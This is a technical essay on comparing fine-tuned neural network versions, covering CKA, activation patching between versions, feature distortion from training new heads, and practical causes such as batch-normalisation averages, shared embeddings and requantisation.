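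Woo (2025), in *AutoDiff*, a thesis at MIT, automates this for language models. The tool goes through four steps:

1. Run both versions and record every neuron in the MLPs.
2. Rank the neurons by the gap between their activations in the two versions.
3. For the neurons with the largest gaps, find the inputs on which the versions differ most.
4. Group these neurons into clusters and produce a report that the user can query.

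Woo artificially altered GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the tool found the alterations without being given their locations. In a larger case study on Llama-3.1-8B, the tool compared the base model with several adapted versions and found neurons whose changes corresponded to the topics on which each version had improved or got worse.

The first test is stronger evidence that the tool finds what changed, because its answer is known. The second shows only that the neurons and the performance changed together. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so some will seem related to almost any topic by chance. The third step will also overstate the typical gap, because it uses inputs chosen for their large gap. Measuring the selected neurons again on fresh inputs would help with both problems. Even a gap that appears again on fresh inputs could come from changes in an earlier layer.

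### A case study: the largest change at layer 22

Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used CKA to look for the layers responsible for a harmful change in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers. They compared the original model with a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts that described urgent symptoms, the original recommended immediate care 29.0% of the time and the fine-tuned version 10.8%.

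They ran both versions of the network on the same prompts and calculated CKA at each layer. The early layers stayed similar, while the last three changed, with the largest change at layer 22. The paper's first version (February 2026) used only 15 prompts. The revision used 150 and again found the largest change at layer 22. It also repeated the analysis with paraphrased prompts, and with three fine-tunes that started from different random seeds. In both checks, the pattern across layers was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.99.

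These checks show that the peak doesn't depend on the wording of the prompts or on randomness in training. Layer 22 still may not cause the bad advice, which is why Ciaperoni and colleagues label the CKA result "correlational". A fine-tune on harmless text might well produce the same peak.

To test the layer, they then replaced the output of the new version's layer 22 with the old version's while the new version wrote its replies. Recommendations of urgent care rose from 10.8% to 22.6%, about two-thirds of the way back to the old version's 29.0%. The reverse replacement lowered the old version's rate to 10.8%. As a control, they made the same replacement at layer 3 of the new version, which did not raise its rate (7.5%).

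This is good evidence that the difference present at layer 22 affects the advice, but much weaker evidence that the change was made at layer 22. The output of layer 22 includes everything the first 22 layers have added to the residual stream, so replacing it undoes all of their changes. The control at layer 3 doesn't settle where the change was made, because the two versions hardly differed there and the replacement had little to undo. Replacing the output of layer 15 or 20 would be more informative.

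Results from three larger models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, give another reason for caution. In all three, CKA was lowest at the last layer. This doesn't help, because replacing the last layer's output reproduces the old version's predictions. A few neurons with very large values dominated the measure. When Ciaperoni and colleagues rescaled every neuron to the same variance before calculating CKA, the lowest value moved to layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 15 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Replacing layer 15 in Qwen3-4B produced some garbled replies, so they used layer 13, which had the next-lowest value. In Qwen2.5-14B, the lowest value was still at the last layer, so they used the third-from-last layer to match the small model.

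At each of these layers, the replacement made the new version's replies safer and closer to the old version's. That is encouraging for the repair, but it weakens the case for using CKA to choose the layer, because the replacement also worked in the model where CKA hadn't identified the replaced layer.

### Large changes and important parts are often in different layers

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, directly compared the size of representational changes with causal importance. They fine-tuned all the weights of four language models (124 million to 7 billion parameters) on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets per task.

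To measure change, they compared attention patterns. For each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current and earlier tokens. If the old version gives token j the weight aⱼ and the new version gives it aⱼ′, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

Σ aⱼ log(aⱼ / aⱼ′).

The measure is zero if the two versions have the same attention weights, and grows large if the new version gives little weight to tokens that the old one weighted heavily. Li and colleagues averaged it over tokens, inputs and the heads in each layer.

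They estimated each connection's importance with edge attribution patching, which masks the key words in the input, records how the activation passing along each connection changes, and multiplies that change by the gradient of the task score. Because this is only an estimate, they also tested the 400 highest-scoring connections directly by replacing their activations with those from the masked input. Performance fell by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections. Keeping only the top 400 preserved at least 90% of performance.

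A few layers contained most of the important connections, and many had almost none. Changes in attention were spread more evenly, and the layers with the largest changes were often not the ones with the most important connections. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is "only weakly correlated with causal relevance".

This result is a good reason not to treat the most-changed layer as the most important one. But Li and colleagues measured which connections the fine-tuned model needs for the task, whereas a person comparing versions usually wants to know which changes produced the improvement. A connection can be essential and work exactly as it did before fine-tuning, in which case it explains none of the improvement.

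They also calculated CKA between the old and new versions at every layer. For all four models and all six datasets, the largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the network. This is roughly what we would expect if differences from earlier layers accumulate in the residual stream. Ciaperoni and colleagues found a peak at layer 22 of 24 in the small Qwen model, which is 92% of the way through, so their peak may be typical of fine-tuning in general and have little to do with medical advice.

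## Why earlier layers can differ when only the head was meant to change

Suppose a developer replaces the head of an image classifier, trains it on new categories, and finds that the third layer of the backbone gives different activations on the same image. Since a new head can't by itself change the activations of earlier layers, either the backbone's stored values changed during training, or the two runs differed in some other way.

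To tell these apart, compare the backbone's stored values bit for bit. There are three likely results:

- Many backbone weights differ. Training has probably reached the backbone, unless somebody quantised it again.
- Only the embeddings or the running averages in normalisation layers differ. These can change even when the developer has frozen every other part of the backbone.
- Nothing differs. The cause is then in the inputs, the mode the network ran in, or the arithmetic.

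### How training a head can change the backbone

Training computes the gradient of the loss at the output and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For one example, its gradient at the head's input is

g = Vᵀ(p − y),

where V is the head's matrix, p holds the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

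With its old head and the input (1, 2), the toy network with ReLUs produces logits of 3 and −3, so the probabilities are about 0.998 and 0.002. If the correct label is the second class, p − y is (0.998, −0.998). The head's rows are (1, 1) and (2, −1), so g is 0.998 × (1, 1) − 0.998 × (2, −1), or about (−1.00, 2.00).

If the backbone isn't frozen, one gradient descent step of size 0.01 on a single example changes both backbone layers. Layer 1's output goes from (1, 3) to (1, 2.90), and layer 2's goes from (0, 3) to (0, 2.71). Layer 2's first number stays at zero because its ReLU is off, which blocks the gradient.

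Freezing the backbone prevents this, but it is easy to get wrong. In the Keras library, a developer freezes a layer by setting its "trainable" attribute to false. The official guide, *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), warns that the change takes effect only after the developer recompiles the model. Someone who compiles first and freezes afterwards may therefore train the whole backbone by accident.

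The backbone's weights can also change when their gradients are set to zero, because many optimisers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies a weight by 0.99999, so 10,000 steps shrink it by about 10%. This is easy to recognise because the new weights are all the same multiple of the old ones.

The Keras guide also shows how to check a frozen layer by copying its weights before training and comparing them afterwards. Its example allows a tiny tolerance, but frozen weights should match exactly.

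### Why a random head can damage good features

A new head starts with random weights, so its predictions are wrong on most examples and p − y is large. The direction of the gradient g also depends on those random weights, so the backbone adapts to a head that will soon change as it trains.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained why this can do lasting harm. Training changes how the backbone responds to inputs like the training data, but may hardly change its response to very different inputs. The head learns to fit the changed features, so it works badly on inputs whose features hardly changed. They call this feature distortion and proved that it occurs in two-layer linear networks.

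A network with three weights is enough to show the effect. The backbone turns an input (x₁, x₂) into a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained backbone has b = (1, 1), so its feature is already perfect and the head only needs to reach v = 1. Every training input is (1, 0). Since x₂ is always zero, b₂ never receives a gradient. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant throughout training, which determines where v and b₁ end up:

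| Head at the start | Head at the end | Backbone at the end | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0.79 | (1.27, 1) | 1 | 0.79 |
| v = 2 | 1.82 | (0.55, 1) | 1 | 1.82 |
| v = 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both outputs should be 1. All three networks fit the training data perfectly, but the first two are wrong on the unfamiliar input, even though the backbone started out perfect. In the last row, the head was right from the start, so there was no error to pass back and the backbone didn't change.

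This suggests training the head alone first, with the backbone frozen, and only then training everything. Kumar and colleagues compared this with the two simpler methods on image classifiers. They tested on new images like the training data and on ten sets of less similar ones, such as photographs for a network trained on sketches. The table gives the average accuracy:

| Method | Similar images | Less similar images |
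|---|---|---|
| Train the head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train everything, starting with a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping early didn't remove the problem. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen by accuracy on the less similar images, training everything from a random head reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the head. The advantage of training only the head depended on good pretrained features. With a weaker backbone on one animal dataset, training everything scored 71% on the less similar images, while training only the head scored 66%.

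On the same animal dataset, they measured how far the backbone's final activations moved. For images like the training data, the average distance was 0.0188 when they started with a random head and 0.0011 when they trained the head first. For less similar images, the distances were 0.0167 and 0.0009. Activations for the less similar images therefore moved nearly as far as the others, whereas the unfamiliar input's feature in the three-weight network did not move at all, so the theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

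Training the head first reduces the change in the backbone by a factor of 17 to 19 but doesn't eliminate it. The backbone remains identical only if it is frozen throughout training.

### When training the head first helps

The method works partly because a trained head makes better predictions, so p − y is smaller. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that it also works because training the head alone makes its weights much larger. With the language model RoBERTa-base on one small dataset, the head's norm grew from 0.95 to 24.8.

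A larger head reduces changes to the backbone, even though g is proportional to V, because the resulting change in the features is multiplied by V again to produce the change in the logits. If we double the head, each step moves the features twice as far and the logits four times as far, so the features need to move only half as far for the same change in the logits. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled heads before training the whole model, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. Large heads also give overconfident probabilities, but dividing all the logits by a suitable constant corrects most of this.

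I wouldn't rely on a small head to protect the backbone. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that a new head with small weights can also leave the backbone relatively unchanged, because most of the learning then happens in the head. But the rescaling experiment suggests the opposite for RoBERTa-base, and in the three-weight network b₁ still changed by 27% when the head started at zero.

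*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, summarises the theory as showing that the features barely change if the head is fully trained. This is less likely to hold if the new task needs a feature the backbone lacks. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied a network that already had 20 useful features and had to learn one more. Training the head alone gave the old features the wrong weights, because they had to compensate for the missing one. Once the network began to learn the new feature, the head had to readjust, and the old features changed too.

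They measured the damage by refitting the head on the original task and checking how much worse the network had become. Training the head first only delayed the damage, which ended up about as large as when they trained everything from the start. Giving the backbone a much lower learning rate than the head largely avoided the damage, as did penalising the backbone's weights for moving away from their old values, but both methods needed more passes through the data.

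Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite on their animal dataset, where training the head first beat both alternatives. The pretrained features were probably good enough for the new task, so most of the improvement could come from training the head. That would explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have tested it in a large network by varying how much the task needs new features.

Results from practice are mixed too. *PAGE* (2026), a model that estimates where people in a picture are looking, got worse when its developers trained the backbone from the start, but improved when they trained the later layers first and the backbone afterwards. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that, on recordings of brain activity, training everything did worse than training only the head in 28 of 109 comparisons. One model, EEGPT,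 lost 5.1 percentage points on average, while another, CBraMod, gained 5.9. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, but it didn't test training the head first, so ordinary overfitting could also have contributed.

### Where the change appears when training reaches the backbone

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measures how change is spread across the layers in 240 fine-tuning runs. The 15 models have up to 6.9 billion parameters and include transformers, a recurrent network and the state-space model Mamba. Billa recorded activations on 290 fixed inputs at seven depths, from a tenth of the way through the network to the last layer, and used Procrustes distance to compare the activations before and after training. For each run, Billa fitted a straight line to the distances across depth. Its slope is positive if change tends to increase towards the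 output.

The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training, which covered 38 combinations of model and training objective with five set-ups each. Two of the set-ups favoured late layers, because one froze the lower half of the network and the other gave lower layers smaller learning rates. The fairest evidence therefore comes from the 38 runs that trained every layer at the same rate, all of which had positive slopes.

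The fitted slope can be positive even when the distance doesn't rise steadily. When Billa trained Pythia-160m to give similar activations to two encodings of the same sentence, the slope was 0.42, but the distance was 0.13 at the first depth, 1.18 at 40% of the way through, and 0.57 at the last layer.

Billa also used CKA to calculate the last layer's share of the total change, summed over the seven depths. This share averaged 37% for RoBERTa-base, 41% for BERT-base, 47% for Pythia-160m, 98% for GPT-2 medium and about 100% for OPT-125m. These figures depend heavily on the measure. In OPT's ordinary language-modelling run, there was hardly any change before the last layer as measured by CKA, but only 56% of the change was at the last layer as measured by Procrustes distance.

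Late layers might change more simply because they receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer's weights changed by 0.1% of their norm at every step. With plain language modelling as the objective, the slopes were as follows:

| Model | Ordinary training | Equal relative updates |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
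| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The slope persisted in OPT-125m and vanished in Pythia-160m. One difference between them is that each block's MLP uses the output of its attention in OPT, while the MLP and attention run in parallel on the same input in Pythia. Among the smaller models, those with OPT's design kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 tests, and those with Pythia's design kept one in 2 of 8. But in the larger pair, Pythia had the steeper slope, so the block design can't be the whole explanation.

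The distance for Pythia-160m also peaked in the middle, which the zero slope doesn't show. It was 0.37 at the first depth, 0.96 at 40% depth, and 0.48 at the last layer. In ordinary training it was 0.09 at 40% depth. So the control changed how the updates were spread and also moved this model much further from its starting point, which makes the two runs hard to compare.

Differences inherited from earlier layers can accumulate even if every layer's own weights change by the same proportion, so a positive slope under equal updates doesn't show that late layers contribute more to the change. Billa treats the remaining slope as a sign of structure in the model, but accumulation could also produce it. Splitting each layer's difference into introduced and inherited parts would help to separate the two explanations.

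All the runs used the model's existing head or no head at all, so the study doesn't measure how a random head affects the backbone. Its results still suggest, as a rough guide, that when training has reached every layer, the difference begins in the early layers and usually grows towards the output.

The runs with a frozen lower half also show that a freeze can easily be incomplete. In BERT-base, trained to predict hidden words, activations a tenth of the way through the network still changed by 0.058, compared with 0.088 when every layer trained at the same rate. Frozen layers can't change their output unless their input changes, so the embeddings presumably kept training. Freezing a layer stops its weights from changing, but the gradient still passes through it to any trainable layers before it.

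### Six other causes

If the developer really did freeze the backbone, one of these is more likely:

| Cause | Where the difference first appears | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the head updated batch-normalisation averages | First batch-normalisation layer | Copy the old averages into the new version | Keep the backbone in evaluation mode while training the head |
| The head shares its matrix with the input embeddings | Embedding lookup | Compare the two embedding matrices | Give the head its own copy before training |
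| Somebody quantised the backbone again | First layer with different codes or scales | Compare the stored codes and scales | Reuse the old quantised backbone |
| Dropout is on | First dropout operator | Run one version twice with different random seeds | Switch to evaluation mode |
| The preprocessing or tokenizer changed | The input itself | Compare the pixel arrays or token numbers | Feed the same saved input to both versions |
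| The compiler chose different routines | First operator that uses a different routine | Repeat both runs in 32 bits | Compile the backbone separately |

The first three change stored values, so an inventory of the files should reveal them. The other three can produce differences even when the two backbones are identical on disk.

#### Batch-normalisation averages

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel of activations and divides by a standard deviation. In training mode it also updates the running averages that it uses in evaluation mode.

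In PyTorch's source code, a batch-normalisation layer in training mode updates its running averages even if its weights are frozen. A developer can therefore freeze every weight in the backbone, train only the head, and still end up with a different backbone. In Keras, freezing a batch-normalisation layer also puts it in evaluation mode, which stops these updates. The averages can start to change again if the developer later unfreezes the layer, so the Keras guide keeps the backbone in evaluation mode even while training its weights.

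The averages can change quickly. By default, PyTorch moves the running mean a tenth of the way towards each batch's mean. If the old mean was 0 and the new images have a mean of 2, the running mean reaches 1.30 after ten batches. With a variance of 1, an input of 1 is then normalized to −0.30 instead of 1. Lowering the learning rate doesn't slow this change, because the update doesn't use gradients.

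PyTorch normally also stores a count of the batches that each of these layers has processed in training mode, so a higher count in the new version confirms the cause. Copying the old averages back makes the backbone match the old version again, but the head learned from activations that were normalised differently, so its accuracy may fall. If it does, the head needs retraining on the restored backbone.

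#### Shared embeddings

Many language models use one matrix both to look up each input token's vector and to calculate the output logits, so changing the head also changes the embeddings. In GPT-2 small, the shared matrix holds 38.6 million of the model's roughly 124 million weights, so training only the head means training almost a third of the model.

Training also changes the head's rows for tokens that aren't in the training text. The gradient for a token's row is its predicted probability minus its target value (p − y), multiplied by the final activation. Every token gets some probability, so almost every row receives a gradient, though rounding may erase the smallest updates.

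If the matrix shared by the embedding and the head is the only cause, feeding the old version's embedding output into the new version's first block should make the output of every later backbone layer match the old version's. The inventory can be confusing because some files store the shared matrix only once, under the embedding's name, and so seem to contain no head.

The developer can avoid this by copying the matrix before training and training only the copy. The developer also has to change the configuration setting that links the two matrices, or the software may link them again when it loads the model. A new classification head normally has its own matrix, so this problem mainly affects heads that predict tokens.

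#### A backbone quantised twice

After attaching a new head, a developer may quantise the whole model to 4 bits again. Even if the full-precision backbone is unchanged, the new codes and scales can differ from the old ones. Suppose a weight is 0.26 and the old scale is 0.10. The nearest code is 3, so the network uses 0.30. If the new scale is 0.09, the code is still 3, but the network uses 0.27.

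Quantising the same backbone twice can produce different weights if the software version or settings differ. Some methods also run sample text through the model to decide how to round, so different text can lead to different weights. If both full-precision backbones are available and match exactly, quantisation must have caused the difference. The simplest remedy is to copy the old backbone's codes and scales byte for byte, then either quantise the new head or leave it in 16 bits.

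#### Dropout

Freezing a layer doesn't generally switch off dropout, because dropout depends on whether the network is in training mode, which is set separately from whether the weights can change. A dropout rate of 10% sets each activation to zero with a probability of 0.1 and divides the rest by 0.9. The output of the first dropout operator therefore differs from that of a run without dropout by about √(0.1/0.9), or 33%, in relative L2 norm. Rounding differences at the same place would usually be far smaller.

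Running one version twice with different random seeds should reveal the problem. With the same seed, both runs may drop the same activations and agree exactly. But using the same seed for the old and new versions doesn't guarantee that they drop the same activations. If the software creates a randomly initialized head after setting the seed, this uses up some of the random numbers, and the backbone then drops different activations.

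#### Preprocessing and tokenizers

Image models need pixel values on a particular scale. The Keras guide's example, a network called Xception, needs values from −1 to 1. A pixel value of 51 should become −0.6, but a new pipeline that scales pixels from 0 to 1 would turn it into 0.2. The outputs of every layer in the backbone could then differ, even though the backbone is unchanged. The guide recommends building the scaling into the model so that nobody has to reproduce it elsewhere.

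Adding special tokens to a language model for a new task may change how its tokenizer splits or numbers text. Comparing the two versions' token IDs for the same text reveals this before either network runs.

Feeding both versions the same saved input removes the preprocessing difference when comparing backbones, but the developer still has to decide which preprocessing to use in practice. If the new head learned from pixels on the wrong scale, restoring the right scale may make its predictions worse until the developer retrains the head.

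#### Compiler choices

Before a network runs, a compiler may combine neighbouring operators and choose a routine, called a kernel, for each part of the graph. Replacing the head changes the graph, so the compiler may also choose a different kernel for a backbone operator. The new kernel does the same calculation but may round differently.

One can distinguish rounding differences from a real change by repeating both runs in 32 bits with the same stored weights. Float32 keeps 16 more binary digits than bfloat16, so rounding differences should shrink by a factor of around 2¹⁶, or 65,000, while the effect of a changed weight should stay about the same size. Some GPUs multiply 32-bit numbers at reduced precision to save time, and the test works properly only with this turned off.

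Compiling the backbone and head as two separate graphs usually gives both versions the same backbone kernels. Running both versions without the compiler also works but is slower. If neither option is practical, the measured noise floor has to include the differences caused by mismatched kernels.

Several of these causes can occur together, so it is worth running the comparison again after each correction.

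## Swapping activations between versions to test what depends on earlier layers

When training has changed the backbone, most late layers have new weights and also receive changed input. Comparing their outputs between versions doesn't show whether the new weights would do anything useful without the changes to earlier layers. Testing that requires running the new late layers on the old version's activations.

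Activation patching across versions means running both versions on the same input, overwriting some of one version's activations with the other's, and letting the patched run continue. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this at layer 22 of their medical-advice model, but their patch couldn't show which layers had produced the difference.

### Pasting one version's activations into the other

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to explain why a language model got better at keeping track of objects after training on arithmetic. They described objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and then asked what one of the boxes contained. The original model, Llama-7B, got 66% right. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of it that had trained on arithmetic, got 82%, although the task involves no arithmetic.

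A set of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B could do the task as well as the whole model. The same heads on their own scored 73% in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, so most of the ability was in the same heads in all three models. Some of these heads locate the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and a last group uses it to fetch the object.

Prakash and colleagues then ran the versions on the same texts and copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from a fine-tuned version into Llama-7B. Copying the fetching heads' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned version. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism already present in Llama-7B.

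We can infer less from this about the weights of the fetching heads. Their outputs are nearly the answer itself, and the fine-tuned version computed them from its own activations in earlier layers. Pasting them in could therefore restore the accuracy even if the improvement arose somewhere in those earlier layers.

The forum post *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* (2026) has a more extreme case. It examines a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and describes the fine-tune as a LoRA on the last matrix of the MLPs, which would leave the attention heads' weights unchanged. Yet a search over 1,008 parts of the network, including slices of the MLPs, selected 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. Replacing those heads' outputs with the original model's raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, compared with 30 for the original. If the heads' weights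 were unchanged, the differences the patch corrected came from earlier layers, and the patch located heads downstream of the weights that training changed.

### The four-combination test

To learn whether the new late layers depend on the upstream changes, one has to try them with and without those changes. Zhou does this with four runs. Choose a boundary partway through the network. Let Y(u, l) be the score when version u computes everything up to the boundary and version l computes the rest. The score is the logit of the token the new version prefers minus the logit of the token the old version prefers. Replacing the late layers then has one effect on the old state and another on the new state:

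Δ_old = Y(old, new) − Y(old, old)

Δ_new = Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)

The difference C = Δ_new − Δ_old is the same interaction as in the earlier split of a difference, but for a whole stack of layers. If C is near zero, the new late layers have about the same effect whether they receive the old version's activations or the new version's. If C is positive, their effect is larger when the earlier layers have changed too.

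In the toy network with ReLUs, somebody altered layer 2 and the head. Put the boundary just before the head, and let the score be the second logit on the input (2, 0):

| | Old head | New head | Effect of the new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old layers 1 and 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| New layers 1 and 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The interaction is 6 − 4 = 2, as before.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives each part a single share by averaging its effect over every order in which the changes could happen. The new head adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, an average of 5. The same is true of the upstream change, so each part gets 5 of the total 10.

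The equal split hides whether the effect of one change depends on the other, which is what the test was meant to measure. If the four values were −2, −2, −2 and 8, neither change would do anything without the other, and each part would still get 5. Each would also get 5 if the values were −2, 3, 3 and 8, where the two changes are independent. It is better to report Δ_old and C, and to add the Shapley shares only if somebody needs them.

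If only the head has changed, the interaction must be zero, because both versions pass the same activations to the head and replacing it has the same effect in both rows of the table. In the toy network without the change to layer 2, both effects would be 4. The test is therefore useful for checking a supposedly frozen backbone. An interaction above the noise floor means that the backbone changed or that the runs weren't comparable.

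A zero interaction does not show that the backbone is unchanged. On the input (1, 2), the altered layer 2 gives the same output as the old one, so the interaction is zero even though the backbone has changed. An average near zero can also result from positive interactions on some inputs cancelling negative ones on others.

The interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the score, in logits, is 0 in the old version, 4 in each hybrid and 9 in the new version. The late layers add 4 on the old state and 5 on the new one, so C is 1. If we convert the scores into the probability of choosing the new version's token over the old one's, the late layers add 48 percentage points on the old state but less than 2 on the new one, where the probability was already about 98%. The interaction is then strongly negative.

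### Running the test on a language model

Zhou lets both versions continue the same prompt, always choosing the most likely token, until they first disagree. The two tokens they choose at that point define the score. The four runs then need some care:

1. Give all four the same tokens, up to the point of disagreement.
2. Replace the residual stream at every position. Attention in the late layers reads earlier tokens, so patching only the last position would leave the rest of the text in the other version's state.
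3. Recompute the keys and values in attention's cache. A cache from the wrong run would bring in late-layer activations that the hybrid never computed.
4. Paste each version's own state back into itself. The output should match an ordinary run. In Zhou's runs the logits matched exactly.
5. Use the same readout, meaning the final normalisation and the head, in all four runs.

Replacing the whole residual stream at the boundary is equivalent to running a network with one version's early layers and the other's late layers.

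#### When the head has changed too

Zhou uses the new version's readout throughout, which limits the comparison to the layers between the boundary and the head. The test therefore can't detect a changed head. If a developer had replaced only the head, all four values would be identical and the test would show no change. In the toy network, using the new head throughout would give the values 2, 2, 8 and 8, so the head's effect would appear to be zero and the total change would be 6 instead of 10.

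If the head is in question, it can be treated as part of the late layers, so that each version's late layers always run with that version's head. It can also be treated as a third part, which gives eight combinations of early layers, late layers and head. Running all eight takes little extra compute, because the four runs already supply the final activations and only the head has to run again. When the two heads have different classes, the score should compare two classes that both heads have. If they share fewer than two, no such score exists, and the comparison can go no further than the final activations.

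Zhou repeated the main analysis with the old version's readout, and the average interaction changed only from 1.68 to 1.70 logits, so the choice of readout hardly affects the interaction in those models. Both conventions leave out the heads' own contribution.

#### Choosing the boundary and the positions

Swapping activations at one layer boundary may not be enough, because the effect can vary widely between layers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared a base model, OLMo 2 7B, with the checkpoint that followed its first round of fine-tuning. The base model was poor at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and the fine-tuned checkpoint was much better. Laubrock pasted the checkpoint's activations into the base model only at the tokens of the statement. This transferred 22% of the improvement at layer 10, 82% at layer 12, 33% at layer 16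 and none from layer 20 onwards.

Laubrock first tried only layers 8 and 16, where the statement seemed to matter little. By layer 16, most of the difference had moved to the tokens after the statement, and patching those tokens alone transferred 97% of the difference. Patching only some positions is a good way to trace this movement. But a patch to the later tokens includes any information that has already reached them from the statement, so it can't show where the difference began.

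### What the test has found

In the five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models described earlier, a little under a third of the new late layers' effect (0.76 of 2.44 logits) remained without the changes to earlier layers. The models ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the late layers began about 60% of the way through the network. The interaction was positive in every pair, from 1.25 logits for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 for Mistral-7B.

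Swapping in the new late layers changed the most likely token almost as often on the old activations (49% of cases) as on the new ones (53%). But it made the new version's preferred token the most likely in only 22% of cases on the old activations, compared with 51% on the new ones.

A larger change in the late layers does not always depend more on changes in the earlier layers. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers added 3.43 logits on mathematical prompts when given the base model's activations and 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own. The interaction, the difference between these two figures, was −0.15, too small to distinguish from zero.

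The interaction differs in other models trained from the same base. On a common set of 1,400 prompts, it was −0.54 for OpenMath2, 1.57 for Meta's instruction-tuned version and 2.20 for the final version of Tulu 3, an openly documented instruction-tuned model. These released models differ in their data, methods and amount of training, so the comparison can't show why their interactions differ. Further training doesn't always produce an interaction. After Zhou continued the base model's training on code or on biomedical text, the interaction on the same prompts was within 0.02 of zero, although the model trained on biomedical text had an interaction of 0.28 on biomedical prompts.

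#### An experiment with only one difference

Zhou therefore trained pairs of LoRA versions that had to give identical answers. The answers came in one of four formats: plain text, two structured formats (JSON and XML), or with the characters reversed. One version of each pair received an ordinary instruction naming the format. The other received a made-up code such as DAX, and had to learn what it meant. The problems, answers and number of updates were the same. Three runs on each of two base models gave these interactions, in logits:

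| Base model | Run | Ordinary instruction | Made-up code | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The average shift was 5.56 logits for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama, and all six runs shifted in the same direction. Both versions in every pair used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, so the internal difference was not visible in their behaviour.

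A simple explanation is that the old early layers never learned what DAX means. If the new early layers do some of the translating, the new late layers can't complete it without them. Late layers could in principle have learned the codes on their own, since attention gives them access to the code's position, so the result is evidence of how the work was divided between early and late layers.

The negative values for Llama are harder to explain. They mean the late layers had more effect on the old state than on the new one. Perhaps the new early layers had already raised the right token's score, which left less for the late layers to add.

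The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The score compares the correct token with the base model's highest-scoring alternative, which Zhou at first chose separately for each prompt. Because the two prompts differed, the alternatives matched in only 2 of 468 cases, so Zhou switched to a shared one. When the score uses only the correct token's logit, the shift for Llama is almost the same at 4.13, but for Qwen it falls to 2.15, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 5.05.

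### The objection that hybrids are unnatural

Nobody trained the hybrid networks. Their late layers receive activations unlike those they met in training, so a strange output might reflect the mismatch and have little to do with how either version works. The arithmetic makes this a serious worry. Written out in full, the interaction is

C = Y(new, new) + Y(old, old) − Y(new, old) − Y(old, new).

The interaction subtracts both hybrids' scores, so a mismatch that lowered each score by 0.84 logits would account for the whole average interaction of 1.68.

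Damage wouldn't necessarily lower the score, because the score compares two particular tokens. If the damage's only effect were to bring both hybrids' scores to zero, C would equal Y(new, new) + Y(old, old). The first term is normally positive and the second negative, so C could have either sign. OpenMath2 also shows that hybrids can have a large late effect and almost no interaction.

Zhou tested several more specific explanations:

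- The two versions might represent the same information in rotated coordinates. Fitting the best rotation on half of the prompts and applying it to the other half left the interaction at 1.62 logits, compared with 1.61 without it.
- The boundary might be a lucky choice. The interaction was positive in all five pairs at every boundary from 40% of the way through to the last block, where it fell to 0.34.
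- The first disagreement might be an unusual place to look. At random later disagreements the interaction was 56% as large. For the same pair of tokens before the versions disagreed, it was only 3% as large.
- Any disturbance of the same size might do. Shuffling the entries of a vector and flipping some of their signs keeps its length but destroys its content. A control of this kind gave an effect 0.31 times as large.

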